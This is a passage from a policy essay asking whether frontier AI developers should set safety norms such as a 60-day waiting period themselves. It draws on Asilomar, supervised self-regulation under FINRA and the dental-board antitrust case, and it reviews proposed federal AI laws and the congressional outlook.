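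A private norm could also take the place of a law. Legislators who see companies testing and waiting may decide the problem is under control, as David Sacks did when he treated the September accord as complete. The developers can answer that they have asked for laws. Two days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI called on Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

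But some insiders helped to create the regulatory gap they now offer to fill. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that set out to defeat the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. People who have opposed regulation have a weaker claim to set the rules themselves on the grounds that no regulation exists.

### What biologists did at Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Scientists held off, and the following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier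 experiments, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

This is an encouraging precedent for the developers. The scientists acted before any accident, without a law requiring it, and kept their word. The epidemics they feared didn't happen, and the government relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. Given that evidence, most of the experiments may have been safe anyway, so it's hard to say how much harm the precautions prevented.

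Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate. "They were making public policy," he said, "and they were making it in private." The organisers had also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, argues that when experts consider only the risks they know how to manage, they leave the public out of deciding what the technology should be for.

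Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that laypeople could help set rules for technical research. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments, the city council asked for a moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, which the city then wrote into law.

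Berg himself doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas by 2008 many had commercial interests. AI developers have far larger commercial interests. They also get their money from investors and customers, so no public funder can enforce their promises by withholding grants.

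### Why support for a slowdown doesn't appoint the developers

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that found majority support for slowing AI down fits with earlier surveys. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Of those voters, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, and 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

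The public doesn't necessarily trust government regulation more than it trusts developers. According to a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

Developers could cite this support as evidence that they aren't forcing a slowdown on an unwilling public, but that support doesn't authorise them to run the slowdown themselves. The people who told pollsters they wanted slower AI didn't choose a 60-day wait, or agree that Google should enforce it against a start-up. They also can't take back their support if the developers use it badly, because they can't vote out Altman as they could a legislator who set a bad limit.

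### Ways to give outsiders a hold

North Carolina's dental board shows why adding one member of the public to a committee isn't enough. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats and could easily outvote its one consumer member. When salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling providers to stop. Most of the complaints it had received were about low prices, and few were about harm to customers.

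In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that when people in a business control the state board that regulates it, the board is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must be from outside the business and have the power to veto or change the board's decisions. The supervisor must also review the substance of those decisions, because having the power to intervene isn't enough.

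The case concerned state bodies, but its test would suit the 60-day norm. Under that test, a government agency would have to examine whether 60 days was right and be able to change it to 30 or 90. The September accord gives its auditors no such power.

American stockbrokers already work under supervised self-regulation. Their industry body, FINRA, writes rules and can fine or expel members, but it must submit most rule changes to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment. A broker can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Supervision can still fail. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud for years despite repeated warnings, and Madoff had held senior positions in FINRA's predecessor.

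An AI body would need a wider right of appeal. A start-up should be able to argue that a rule is too strict, and a company like Hugging Face should be able to argue that it is too lax. Neither could argue well unless the body published its reasons for the rule. If developers chose 60 days, they should say what they expected to learn in that time and later report what they learned. If publishing some of the evidence would help competitors, they could give it to a regulator and publish a summary.

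Expiry dates would stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent by default, but a safety rule that lapsed during a political deadlock would leave people without its protection. One solution would be to let the power to penalise non-members expire after six months unless the government renewed it, while keeping each developer's promise about its own conduct in force.

### Laws that would move the decision

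Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out what he wants a federal law to do:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
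2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block their release, training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles would give the final decision to people voters can remove. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points, though he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

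Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require what Anthropic already does. That is a good reason for legislators to rewrite the proposals and hear from people who would bear the risks, but a law isn't illegitimate just because a company suggested it.

Anthropic had proposed a more detailed framework in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described its system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, went beyond safety tests and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Setting those limits would affect more people than almost any other decision, so it is one of the least suitable for a company to make.

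Other proposals would give outsiders less power. A draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This would take away a power that voters already have through their states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework that required government evaluation before release but didn't let the evaluator block a model. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a staff shortage would weaken the law.

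Mingdong He prefers laws that prohibit dangerous conduct to laws that require a license for research. *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces his argument that frontier AI research doesn't justify the kind of prior approval required for medicines. A prohibition gives officials less power over who may work on AI, which should appeal to anyone worried about domination. But legislators can prohibit only dangers they can describe in advance, while a test before release might reveal one nobody had thought of.

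Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They are still debating how to act quickly, and one senator has proposed a special committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.
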